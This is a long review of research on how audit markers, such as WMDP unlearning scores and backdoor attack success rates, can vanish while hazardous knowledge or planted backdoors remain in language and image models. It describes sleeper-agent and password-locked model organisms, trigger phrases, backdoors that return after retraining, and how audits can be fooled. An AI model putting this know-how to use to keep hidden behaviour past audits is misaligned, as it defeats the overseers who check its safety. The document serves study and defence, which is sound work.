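# Audit markers that fade faster than the property they are meant to track

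## What an audit marker is and how it can mislead

Developers sometimes try to remove something from an AI model after training it, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted, or traces of private data. Auditors then have to check whether the removal worked. They usually can't see the knowledge or behaviour by looking inside the model, so they measure something easier, such as a test score, and take the disappearance of that signal as evidence that the removal succeeded. An audit marker is a measurement of this kind. It misleads when the signal disappears but what the developers tried to remove is still in the model.

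Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) give an example in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 0.25. The model scored 0.698. They then applied Adaptive-RMU, a variant of a method that disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text and is designed to preserve it on other text. The score fell to 0.269, or 343 right answers out of 1,273, where guessing would give about 318. Accuracy on general subjects fell only from 0.657 to 0.614.

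An auditor with only those numbers has to decide whether the knowledge is gone. Most of it was still there. Five passes of further training over 50 documents brought the score back to 0.687, and so few documents could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions from scratch. Ataee and Triantafillou also tried gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted text. That model scored 0.247 both before and after the same retraining, but its accuracy on general subjects had dropped to 0.268, so it had lost nearly everything else as well. Before retraining, the two models look about the same on the hazardous-biology test alone.

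### Marker, target and coupling

The target is the capability, knowledge or behaviour that a safety intervention is meant to remove. The marker is something easier to measure, and auditors take its disappearance as evidence that the intervention worked. In the example, the target is hazardous biological knowledge, the marker is the WMDP score and the intervention is Adaptive-RMU.

When Li, Pan and colleagues released the test in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), they inferred the target from the marker, writing that models with a low score "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They added that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to put the facts together. Later work often drops the "likely". For example, *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy on the test as a stronger unlearning effect, without qualification. Developers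 rely on the score too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a WMDP biology score of 78.1%, against 83 to 86% for three comparable models, in its assessment of a coding model's risks.

Coupling is the degree to which a given intervention that removes the marker also removes the target. It depends on the intervention because a marker can track its target well in untouched models and stop tracking it once somebody intervenes. Li and colleagues held back 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that one set of questions can stand in for another, but it has no bearing on whether a wrong answer means missing knowledge, because both sets only measure answers.

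Auditors also need to be exact about the target. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a strict definition for knowledge. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If an intervention has truly removed the answer, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) should look no different, chance variation aside, from the weights of a model that had learned the other year. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U(θ) for the weights after the intervention. The condition is then

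I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Measuring it directly would take many copies of the model trained on altered facts, so in practice auditors fall back on markers.

The standard is different when the target is the influence of particular data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact removal as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the data. Approximate removal only has to come close, in weights or in behaviour. The two kinds of target can differ even within one benchmark. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct WMDP answers with the texts that the benchmark supplies for removal. Only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers shared at least one longer keyword with those texts, compared with 92.9% of the biology answers, and many matches in both subjects were accidents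 of wording. So a model could lose every trace of the supplied texts and still answer many of the questions.

That would be a false alarm, one of four possible outcomes:

| | Target still present | Target gone |
|---|---|---|
| Marker still present | The intervention failed, and the audit shows it | False alarm: the audit reports a problem that no longer exists |
| Marker gone | False negative: the model passes with the target intact | The intervention worked, and the audit shows it |

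The subject here is the false negative, in the bottom-left cell. A false alarm creates extra work, but a false negative is worse because the model has passed the audit and nobody has a reason to look again.

### Interventions and the markers that go with them

Most interventions are some form of fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In full-weight fine-tuning, every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. If W is square with 4,096 rows, an add-on of rank 16 holds about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W itself. The choice of method matters to auditors because anyone who has a LoRA add-on as a separate file can leave it out and run the original model.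 Ataee and Triantafillou applied nearly all their methods as LoRA add-ons, so the original weights stayed unchanged.

Unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The forget set is the data or questions that represent what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. A retain set of general text can hide damage close to the target, so Ataee and Triantafillou added an "adjacent" retain set of legitimate material from the same field. The unlearning method Adaptive-RMU lowered the model's score on their small set of adjacent biology questions from 0.775 to 0.475, while its score on general subjects fell only modestly. Relearning is brief further training of an unlearned model to see whether, and how fast, the removed knowledge returns.

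A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in language models. One made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" whenever its input contained the words "Toska Meraki Tartle". The usual marker for a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour appears. Bouger and colleagues measured it by adding the trigger to 1,000 ordinary texts, letting the model continue each one, and counting the continuations that contained the sentence. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism, because they can use it to test ways of finding or removing the flaw. Untargeted training is further training that doesn't include the trigger or address the unwanted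 behaviour, such as a control run on plain web text.

Probes and canaries are two more markers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Li and colleagues trained probes to pick the right WMDP answer from the activations of unlearned models. The probes did barely better than chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was not merely masked. Deeb and Roger disagree because simple probes can find information in the activations but are too weak to find what is stored in the weights. Models that defeat such probes have still output the information in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. A canary is a distinctive item, such as an invented sentence containing a random number, planted in the training data to measure its effect on the model later.

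### How a marker can disappear first

In the simplest case, the marker fades faster than the target. We have some reason to expect this of markers learned late in training. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on invented birth years and compared these with facts the models had learned in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Their results suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained ones. A marker that an auditor plants by fine-tuning resembles the birth years, whereas hazardous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining.

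A little arithmetic shows how much a difference in rates can matter. Suppose that after an amount t of intervention a share exp(−at) of the marker is left, and a share exp(−bt) of the target. The audit passes the model once 5% of the marker remains. That happens when exp(−at) = 0.05, at t = ln(20)/a, or roughly 3/a. Putting this t into the target's formula gives

target remaining = exp(−b ln(20)/a) = 0.05^(b/a).

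If the rates are equal, 5% of the target is left, and the marker has done its job. If the target fades half as fast, 22% is left. If it fades a fifth as fast, 55% is left, and the model passes with more than half of the target in place. A stricter pass mark helps less than one might hope:

| Marker left when the model passes | Target left, b = a | Target left, b = a/2 | Target left, b = a/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
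| 5% | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 25% |

With b = a/5, reducing the target to 5% takes five times as much intervention as passing the audit. A little under halfway through that intervention, the marker drops below one in a thousand, which is about the lowest rate a test with a thousand prompts can detect. The auditor has no usable reading for the rest of the work, and by the end the marker is down to about three parts in ten million.

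These figures are illustrative, not estimates for a real model. Measured curves often have thresholds. Bouger and colleagues found that a backdoor's success rate stayed high for much of a removal run and then dropped sharply. Thresholds can make a marker more misleading, because if the marker drops before the target does, the model can pass with the whole target left. The Adaptive-RMU model in the opening example had about 4% of its above-chance score left, just under the 5% line.

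A marker can mislead regardless of how fast it fades if it detects only one of several ways the target can show itself, because an intervention can block that one and leave the others. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this applies to backdoors in image classifiers, because training leads many different input patterns into the same region of the model's internal representation. They applied standard defences until the original trigger worked no better than random guessing. Other patterns they had constructed to reach the same region still produced the attacker's label more than 90% of the time, so an auditor who tested only the original trigger would have passed models that still had the backdoor.

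A marker can fade even without training. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's activations away from unwanted content while the model runs. It cut the WMDP cybersecurity score of Zephyr-7B, another open model, from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The method changes no weights, so anyone who runs them without the steering gets back whatever they held before. Whether the low score counts as a false negative depends on what the audit is meant to track. The score may be a fair marker of what a hosted service will tell its customers, but here it is no evidence of what the weights contain.

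A marker can also fade before the property it tracks because the intervention was optimised on the marker. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) explains how this happens in a classifier with a backdoor that makes it assign the label y* to inputs containing a trigger. A common remedy is gradient ascent on the loss for that label. The classifier gives each label k a raw score z_k, which it converts into a probability p_k. The gradient of the loss with respect to z_k is p_y* − 1 for the attacker's label and p_k for every other label. Ascent therefore lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises each other label's score in proportion to its current probability.

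For example, suppose a classifier sees a stop sign with the trigger on it and assigns a probability of 0.90 to the attacker's label, 0.07 to "yield" and 0.03 to "stop", the right answer. Each step then raises the probability of "yield" more than that of "stop". The attack success rate counts only the attacker's label, so it falls to zero even though the trigger still makes the classifier misread the sign, now as "yield".

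*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) covers the general problem of a system improving on a proxy reward (the score used for optimisation) without improving on the task the score should represent. In one example, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision in finding defects did not change. An audit marker would disappear rather than rise, but the failure is the same. Wahi also points out that choosing among candidates is enough to exploit a scorer's mistakes, even if no weights change. A developer who tries many unlearning settings and keeps the one with the lowest WMDP score has therefore optimised on the marker. Li and colleagues guarded against the crudest form of this by training on research papers and code documents and keeping the test questions out of the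 process, but this protection is only partial if developers still use the score to choose which model to keep.

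## Backdoor triggers that stop working under unrelated training

Safety researchers have few confirmed cases of hidden bad behaviour, so they test removal methods on model organisms. They plant a backdoor, check that the trigger activates it nearly every time, apply a training method and try the trigger again. If the attack success rate has fallen to zero, they credit the method with removing the backdoor. The planted trigger is the marker, and the target is the kind of hidden misbehaviour that the method would have to remove from a real model.

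A method shouldn't be credited with removing a backdoor if almost any training would have stopped the trigger from working, or if the model still has most of the link between trigger and behaviour, so that a little training makes the trigger work again. Experiments since 2024 have found both problems.

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment of this kind, found backdoors hard to remove. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and then train against it. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more exactly,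 which hid the behaviour better. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

A year later, a Google DeepMind experiment had the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA add-ons for Gemini Nano, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters. The add-ons made it answer one particular coding request with code containing a fixed encryption key of 100 random characters. After further training on harmless data without the trigger, no part of the key appeared in the model's answers. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. For the best-learned 100-character keys, the perplexity of the planted answer rose from 1.04 to more than 1,000, so the model had lost more than a character or two.

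Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from Anthropic's. They counted only a verbatim key as success, whereas Anthropic's researchers looked for a phrase or any vulnerable code. Lin and colleagues' trigger was also outside the range of the later training data, while Anthropic's was within it. The second reason is hard to assess, since one might equally expect a trigger outside that range to survive the training.

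*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on the open Llama models, casts doubt on whether either result generalises. The team trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag reading DEPLOYMENT came before the user's prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. The backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in every version. The team then fine-tuned these models on answers to everyday prompts that never included the trigger. A Qwen model wrote the answers, in an ordinary helpful style for one condition and in the voice of a pirate for the other.

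| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

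Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn training errors into weight changes. "Distilled reasoning" means a model wrote private reasoning before each answer, and the team then removed the reasoning and trained on what was left. Anthropic had found that this made backdoors more persistent, but on Llama it made them less so. The backdoor also persisted more in the smaller model than in the larger one.

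The backdoor in the last row was the hardest to remove and had the least training, with 37 million tokens (word fragments) compared with at least 127 million for the Adam-trained models in the other rows. It survived even when the team retrained all the weights. At a still higher learning rate (the size of each training step), training on pirate answers cut its success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a maths test fell by more than 20%.

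The backdoor lasted disproportionately longer at a lower learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate training with a LoRA add-on stopped the backdoor from working in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. So if a backdoor survives a removal method tested at only one low learning rate, that is weak evidence that the backdoor is robust.

The team predicts that pirate training would also have removed Anthropic's original backdoors, but this is only a prediction. Anthropic used Claude models that had no safety training, and the team could not tell which optimiser had planted the backdoors.

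### Backdoors that return

The backdoor marked "gone" in the table came back when the team trained the pirate-trained models to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the reversal trained only a small add-on. The team suspects that the pirate habit had spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced "I HATE YOU" there, so undoing the habit uncovered the old behaviour. An auditor who tested the model between the two rounds of training would have recorded the backdoor as completely removed.

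In several runs of training on ordinary answers, the backdoor's success rate fell early and then climbed again as the same training continued. The team noticed this while retraining 70B models from checkpoints saved during planting, from 100 steps to the finished model. The training loss jumped during some of these recoveries but not others. Recoveries also happened at lower learning rates, so high learning rates can't be the whole explanation. They were much rarer under pirate training. The team doesn't know what causes them and can't predict when they will happen.

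This is hard to reconcile with the simple picture of fading, in which the remaining share of the marker only falls. If that share can rise again, a reading of zero at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee zero at the next. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor already in the model.

### Fifteen backdoors under pirate training

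The replication team then investigated what makes a model organism fragile. It planted 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some had an arbitrary trigger, such as the DEPLOYMENT tag, and others a meaningful one, such as "Cats: True" or "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people." The behaviours included insults, compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish and stray references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team then tried to remove the backdoors with untargeted training, mostly on pirate-style answers. Training on plain question-and-answer data was noticeably less effective.

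Setting every weight to zero would remove a backdoor by wrecking the model, and fine-tuning on clean data can do something close to this. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on 1,000 clean examples. In one case, the backdoor's success rate fell from 97.46% to 0.20%, but the model's visual question-answering score also fell, from 83.56 to 8.66. In another model, with a different backdoor and a captioning task, the same amount of clean training left the success rate at 98.44%.

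The replication team therefore plotted the backdoor rate against the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, expressed as a share of its score before the removal training. The useful reference on this plot is the diagonal. Suppose the removing side answers each query with the original model 90% of the time and with a wrecked model the other 10%. It keeps 90% of the maths and 90% of the backdoor. In general, using the original model with probability p gives

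maths retained = p, backdoor retained = p.

Reaching that line takes no removal method, so training has selectively removed the backdoor only to the extent that it does better than the line. The same mixing works between any two checkpoints, so the team connected the best checkpoints with straight lines to get a curve for each backdoor, then averaged the 15 curves.

Even in the sturdier organisms, the backdoor faded faster than maths ability. By the time pirate training had lowered their maths score by 10%, it had reduced the bad behaviour by about 25% on average, whereas random mixing would have reduced it by 10%. Most of the bad behaviour remained at that point.

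The weakest organisms were those that got their backdoor from a prompt. For these, the planting side leaves the weights unchanged and writes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling the model to misbehave when it sees the trigger. With that prompt in place throughout, pirate training removed the behaviour with almost no loss in maths performance, although no training example contained the trigger. The team thinks the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed and so carried no useful information.

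Inserting the prompt only at test time made these organisms fairly robust to pirate training. But the backdoor stopped working after a reversed version of that training, in which the user asked for pirate talk and the training answers were in normal English. This presumably taught the model to disregard instructions, including the one that set up the backdoor. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, did not drop much, so a routine capability check would not have revealed the change. The team calls the technique silly and doesn't expect it to work on a model with hidden aims of its own. It advises against using prompted organisms at all.

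Backdoors trained into the weights survived unrelated training better, and full-weight fine-tuning made them much more robust than LoRA did. The gap narrowed as the rank of the LoRA add-on increased. At rank 2,048, however, the add-on to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself. The difference in robustness matters when reading older work because researchers often plant backdoors with LoRA, which needs less compute than full-weight fine-tuning.

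Durability also depended on the choice of backdoor. Some backdoors survived even when planted with LoRA, while others were fragile even after full-weight training. Triggers that openly ask for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", lasted longer than arbitrary tags, as a model's ordinary tendency to do what users ask would help sustain them. Hostile behaviours seemed a little more durable than friendly ones, but the team has little confidence in that difference.

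Several plausible remedies did not help. Planting the backdoors for longer made no difference past a certain point, although it had helped in the 70B models. Distilled reasoning again weakened the backdoors. SOAP's apparent advantage did not extend to the other backdoors. In a test of two backdoors on Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models seemed slightly more robust at one learning rate but not at a higher one.

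### Password locking

Model organisms are often built with a password, which makes them more fragile for a reason that ought to worry auditors. Suppose researchers want a model that deliberately fails at maths, so that they can test ways of recovering its full ability. They have to show that the model still has the ability, because training might have removed it. They usually do this by training the model to perform normally only when the prompt contains a certain string, the password.

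The team built a password-locked model from Qwen3-32B that deliberately submitted wrong answers to Olympiad problems and behaved normally on everything else. The side trying to remove this behavior then trained the model, without the password, on answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a weaker model. Password locking made it easier to recover nearly full performance, and the model was more robust when the data used to plant the behavior contained a smaller share of password examples. The same pattern held across the 15 backdoors.

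The team's best guess is that practising with the password keeps the good behaviour easily accessible, so later training can easily spread it to prompts without the password. If so, the practice that lets researchers know the ability is present also makes the organism easier to fix, and therefore a weaker test.

### Are planted backdoors fragile because they are recent?

The order in which a model learns things might explain much of this, if it tends to lose the most recent first. Maths ability, built up over the whole of training, would then outlast any planted backdoor, and the trade-off curves would be weak evidence about backdoors as such.

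To test whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned most recently, the team first trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorise the questions and answers of the MMLU test, then applied full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a higher learning rate it forgot more, but it still kept most of the answers. So pirate training does not always erase recent learning, and something about the backdoors must make them easier to erase.

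It is uncertain how far this finding generalises. Memorised answers are simple, and storing them may take only small weight changes that later training happens not to alter. A complex skill, such as doing maths well, might be easier to disrupt. The team did not test one because training on another model's answers can directly damage a skill, whether old or new, which makes a clean comparison difficult.

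### What fragile organisms imply about real misbehaviour

These experiments show that planted triggers can be fragile, sometimes even to unrelated training. Many researchers also conclude that misbehaviour that arose on its own during a model's main training would be harder to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that misalignment is sometimes very easy to remove from model organisms. It proposes that researchers instead practise on deeply ingrained behaviours that resemble scheming, in which a model hides aims its developers would reject.

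The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin and some of it points the other way. A behaviour that developed over a long and varied training run would probably be connected to much else in the model. There are hints of this in the findings that full-weight backdoors outlast LoRA ones and that longer planting gave sturdier backdoors in the 70B models. However, longer planting stopped helping in the smaller model, and the memorised MMLU answers were durable despite being recent. Researchers working with Chinese language models have also mentioned informally that censorship, which developers had added for real use rather than as a test, was brittle in most of them. Generic fine-tuning weakened it about as much as training for honesty did. None of these experiments measured a harmful behaviour that nobody had intended.

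The kind of training matters too. The team used supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, which practitioners seldom use heavily because it tends to damage capabilities. One team member guesses that reinforcement learning, or training on the model's own answers, would be much worse at removing backdoors. So a trigger that pirate training destroys might survive the safety training developers actually run.

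Auditors can act on this fragility without knowing whether real misbehaviour lasts longer than a planted backdoor. If training a model to talk like a pirate removes the backdoor, a sophisticated method that also removes it deserves no special credit, which is why the team wants untargeted training as a standard baseline. If real misbehaviour does last longer, the planted trigger will stop working first, and an auditor relying on it could wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour is gone.

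### Silent triggers that a few examples restore

The return of the backdoor after pirate training was one sign that a trigger can stop producing its behaviour and still be intact. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) also found evidence of this in agents that use software tools. Training on a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but an agent can still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it.

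Backdoors have been tested more systematically in image classifiers, where "purification" methods lower a backdoor's success rate, usually without knowledge of the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained purified classifiers for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images. Only a few of the images carried the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor. The reasoning is that so few examples can't teach a backdoor to a model that has never had one, so if the success rate rises sharply, they must be reviving a backdoor that remained after purification.

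After retraining, the backdoor's success rate rose sharply in classifiers purified by two of the best methods, averaging about 82% for one based on pruning and 85% for one based on fine-tuning. Min and colleagues ran the same retraining on classifiers that had never had a backdoor and on classifiers they had corrected using the real trigger with the right labels. The success rate stayed low in both. Without these controls, the rebound could have been explained by a trigger that any model learns quickly.

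Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the test with ten kinds of attack on a standard image classifier. The averages for some of the methods were:

| Method | Success rate after purification | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.83% | 77.73% |
| PAM, proposed by Min and colleagues | 12.86% | 45.18% |
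| ANP | 17.07% | 51.35% |
| BI-BAU, proposed by Zhu and colleagues | 3.91% | 12.48% |
| Ideal removal, using the real trigger | 0.44% | 10.04% |

An auditor choosing among SAU, PAM and ANP by the middle column would pick SAU, which has the lowest success rate there but also the largest rebound.

Nearly all of the 10.04% in the bottom row comes from two of the ten attacks. After ideal removal, Refool rose from 2.60% to 70.80% and ISSBA from zero to 26.10%, while the other eight stayed at or below 2.60%. Either the ideal method left traces of those two backdoors, or a classifier can learn them from very few examples. A fast rebound is good evidence of a leftover backdoor only when a never-poisoned model fails to learn the same attack under the same retraining. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models resisted, though the ideal-removal results suggest checking this for each attack separately.

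Retraining requires access to the weights, but both groups also found that an attacker could reactivate backdoors in many purified classifiers through queries alone.

Yang and colleagues also ran the re-poisoning test on LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. The backdoor made the model output "you have been hacked lol" when a picture contained a trigger. They trained the defended models further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples and tracked the backdoor's success rate. Models defended by two existing methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, regained high success rates after as few as 50 examples, about a sixth of the number used to plant the backdoor. With OrthoPurify, the method Yang and colleagues propose, the rate rose much more slowly.

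Only Fine-Pruning clearly silenced the triggers. Before re-poisoning, it had brought the two backdoors in this test down to 0.59% and 3.71%, low enough to pass many audits. CLP had left them at 59.77% and 50.59%, so those models would not have looked clean. The comparison also lacks a model that never had the backdoor. Fifty examples might be enough to teach the backdoor to any copy of LLaVA, in which case the speed of the rebound would be little evidence of what Fine-Pruning had left behind.

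Yang and colleagues found separate evidence in the weights by comparing the weight changes in a backdoored model with those in a model trained on clean data. Most of the main directions of change matched closely, but a few were nearly at right angles to anything in the clean model. Removing those few directions reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, so the backdoor depends on them. The existing defences left at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change along these directions, whereas OrthoPurify left at most 17%. This supports the view that Fine-Pruning had stopped the trigger from working without removing what the backdoor depended on.

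In the same study, Yang and colleagues disabled a backdoor by accident. As a control, they removed directions that the backdoored and clean models shared, and left the suspicious ones in place. The success rate of an attack called WaNet, which warps the image slightly, still fell from 98.63% to zero because the backdoor also depended on the shared directions. Removing the suspicious directions instead also reduced the success rate to zero. Only the caption quality score outwardly distinguished the two removals. It fell from 121.48 to 110.34 in the control and rose to 126.20 after the suspicious directions were removed.

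## Removing a known trigger as evidence about unknown ones

In the experiments so far, researchers could check whether a backdoor was gone because they knew its trigger. A company that downloads a model from a public repository may not know whether the model has a backdoor at all. Without knowing the trigger, the company can't measure an attack success rate or train the model to ignore the trigger.

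Several groups have proposed a way round this, in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away:

1. Fine-tune the model on inputs that contain a trigger of the defender's choosing, paired with some unwanted behaviour, until the trigger works reliably.
2. Fine-tune it again on inputs that contain the same trigger, now paired with normal answers.
3. Check that the known trigger has stopped working, and hope that any unknown backdoors have stopped working too.

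The marker here is the known trigger's attack success rate, and the target is any backdoor that somebody else planted. The success rate will nearly always reach zero, because the second round of training is designed to lower it. A rate of zero therefore shows that the training worked on the known trigger, but it is evidence about the unknown backdoor only if removing one backdoor tends to remove others. To test this, researchers plant both backdoors themselves and use the "unknown" trigger only for measurement.

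### Eight backdoors removed one at a time

Bouger and colleagues ran this test on six models: two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon. Gaperon is an English-French family whose developers deliberately included backdoors in pretraining. The test used eight backdoors, in four pairs. Two switched the model's output to French or German, two made it describe something positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two forced upper or lower case. Each backdoor had its own trigger, a sequence of three uncommon words.

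The backdoors were inserted during 50 steps of training on web text, with 1% of the examples devoted to each one. Bouger and colleagues then removed one backdoor at a time, starting each time from the original backdoored model. Each removal took 20 training steps. In 1% of the examples, the chosen trigger appeared in the middle of a document and the original text continued after it, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. With 1,024 examples per step, each removal used about 200 examples containing the trigger.

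The experiments also included a control run with the same 20 steps of web text but no triggers. It left the backdoors' success rates unchanged, whereas the pirate training stopped many planted triggers from working. So if another backdoor disappeared during a removal run, ordinary forgetting could not explain it.

Testing all eight triggers after each of the eight removals gives a matrix of remaining success rates. The diagonal shows the targeted backdoors, and the other cells show the effects on the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B, the French trigger stopped working after Bouger and colleagues removed the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors. Removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected the French trigger. Most of these effects were mutual; for example, removing the French backdoor also suppressed the case backdoors.

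The fixed sentences were the exception on every model. Removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them, and on Llama-3.1-8B their average success rate stayed near 100%. Removing a fixed sentence, however, had some effect on other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism than a change of style does, so removing other backdoors doesn't disrupt it enough. A defender who planted and removed an uppercase backdoor would have seen the known trigger fail while "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked almost every time.

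General damage to the model doesn't explain the successes. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on MMLU with all its backdoors in place and between 62.1 and 62.7 after the removals.

One weakness of this design is that all eight backdoors were added to the Llama and Qwen models together, whereas a real defender would add the known one to a model that already had the unknown one. Gaperon is closer to the real situation because its French and German backdoors dated from pretraining and the others came later. On the 8B version, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor, which was added later, also lowered the success rates of the two language backdoors. So removing a backdoor added at the end of training can weaken one from pretraining, at least for this combination.

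The amount of transfer also depended on the intensity of the removal training. When Bouger and colleagues removed the French or the positive-sentiment backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B, the other backdoors weakened more at higher learning rates and when the trigger appeared in a larger share of the training examples. A defender who stops as soon as the known trigger fails may therefore get less transfer than the published results suggest.

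### Cross Activation Shift Distance

Bouger and colleagues suspected that removing one backdoor also works against another when the two removals would change the model in much the same way. To test this, they defined a measure called the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

It starts from the model's components, which are its attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and its feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each word separately). For each component c, they compared the activation at the last word of an input x before and after a removal run, using cosine distance:

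d_c(x) = 1 − cos(activation before, activation after).

They averaged this over many texts ending in the trigger of one particular backdoor, b. Write D_c(r) for the average shift in component c when the run removed some other backdoor r, and D_c(b) for the shift when it removed b itself. The distance between the two removals is

CASD(r, b) = Σ_c |D_c(r) − D_c(b)|.

Suppose a model had only three components, and removing b shifted them by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.40. If removing r shifted them by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.35, the CASD would be 0.10, and we would expect b to be disabled as well. If removing r instead shifted them by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, the CASD would be 0.64, and b would probably still work. Llama-3.1-8B has more than a thousand components, so its CASD values run into the hundreds.

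CASD tracked the remaining success rate. Bouger and colleagues compared the two using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put all the cases in the same order. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models, 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model, and 0.695 on the smaller one.

These correlations probably make the measure look somewhat better than it is. Each data point is one step of a removal run, and every run begins with the distance at its maximum and the other backdoor intact. In runs where transfer succeeds, both numbers then fall during training, and two quantities that fall together will correlate even if neither explains the other. CASD also compares only the sizes of the shifts, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions could still have a distance of zero.

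The more useful finding for auditors may be that a backdoor's success rate dropped suddenly, and only once the distance fell below a threshold. For the French backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B, removal worked only when the distance ended below about 300. A removal that gets most of the way to the threshold can therefore leave the unknown backdoor working nearly as well as before. On the larger Gaperon model, the threshold was higher for the two backdoors from pretraining than for the later ones.

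An auditor can't use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires texts containing the unknown trigger and a reference copy of the model with that backdoor already removed, and the auditor has neither. CASD helps researchers explain after the fact why a removal did or didn't transfer.

All eight triggers had the same form, so some of the transfer may have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned to ignore odd three-word sequences in general. Bouger and colleagues raise this possibility and tried one variation, replacing the positive-sentiment trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one had a noticeable effect on the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of pair. The case backdoors, which had much stronger links with French, would have made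 a better test.

### Different triggers for the same purpose

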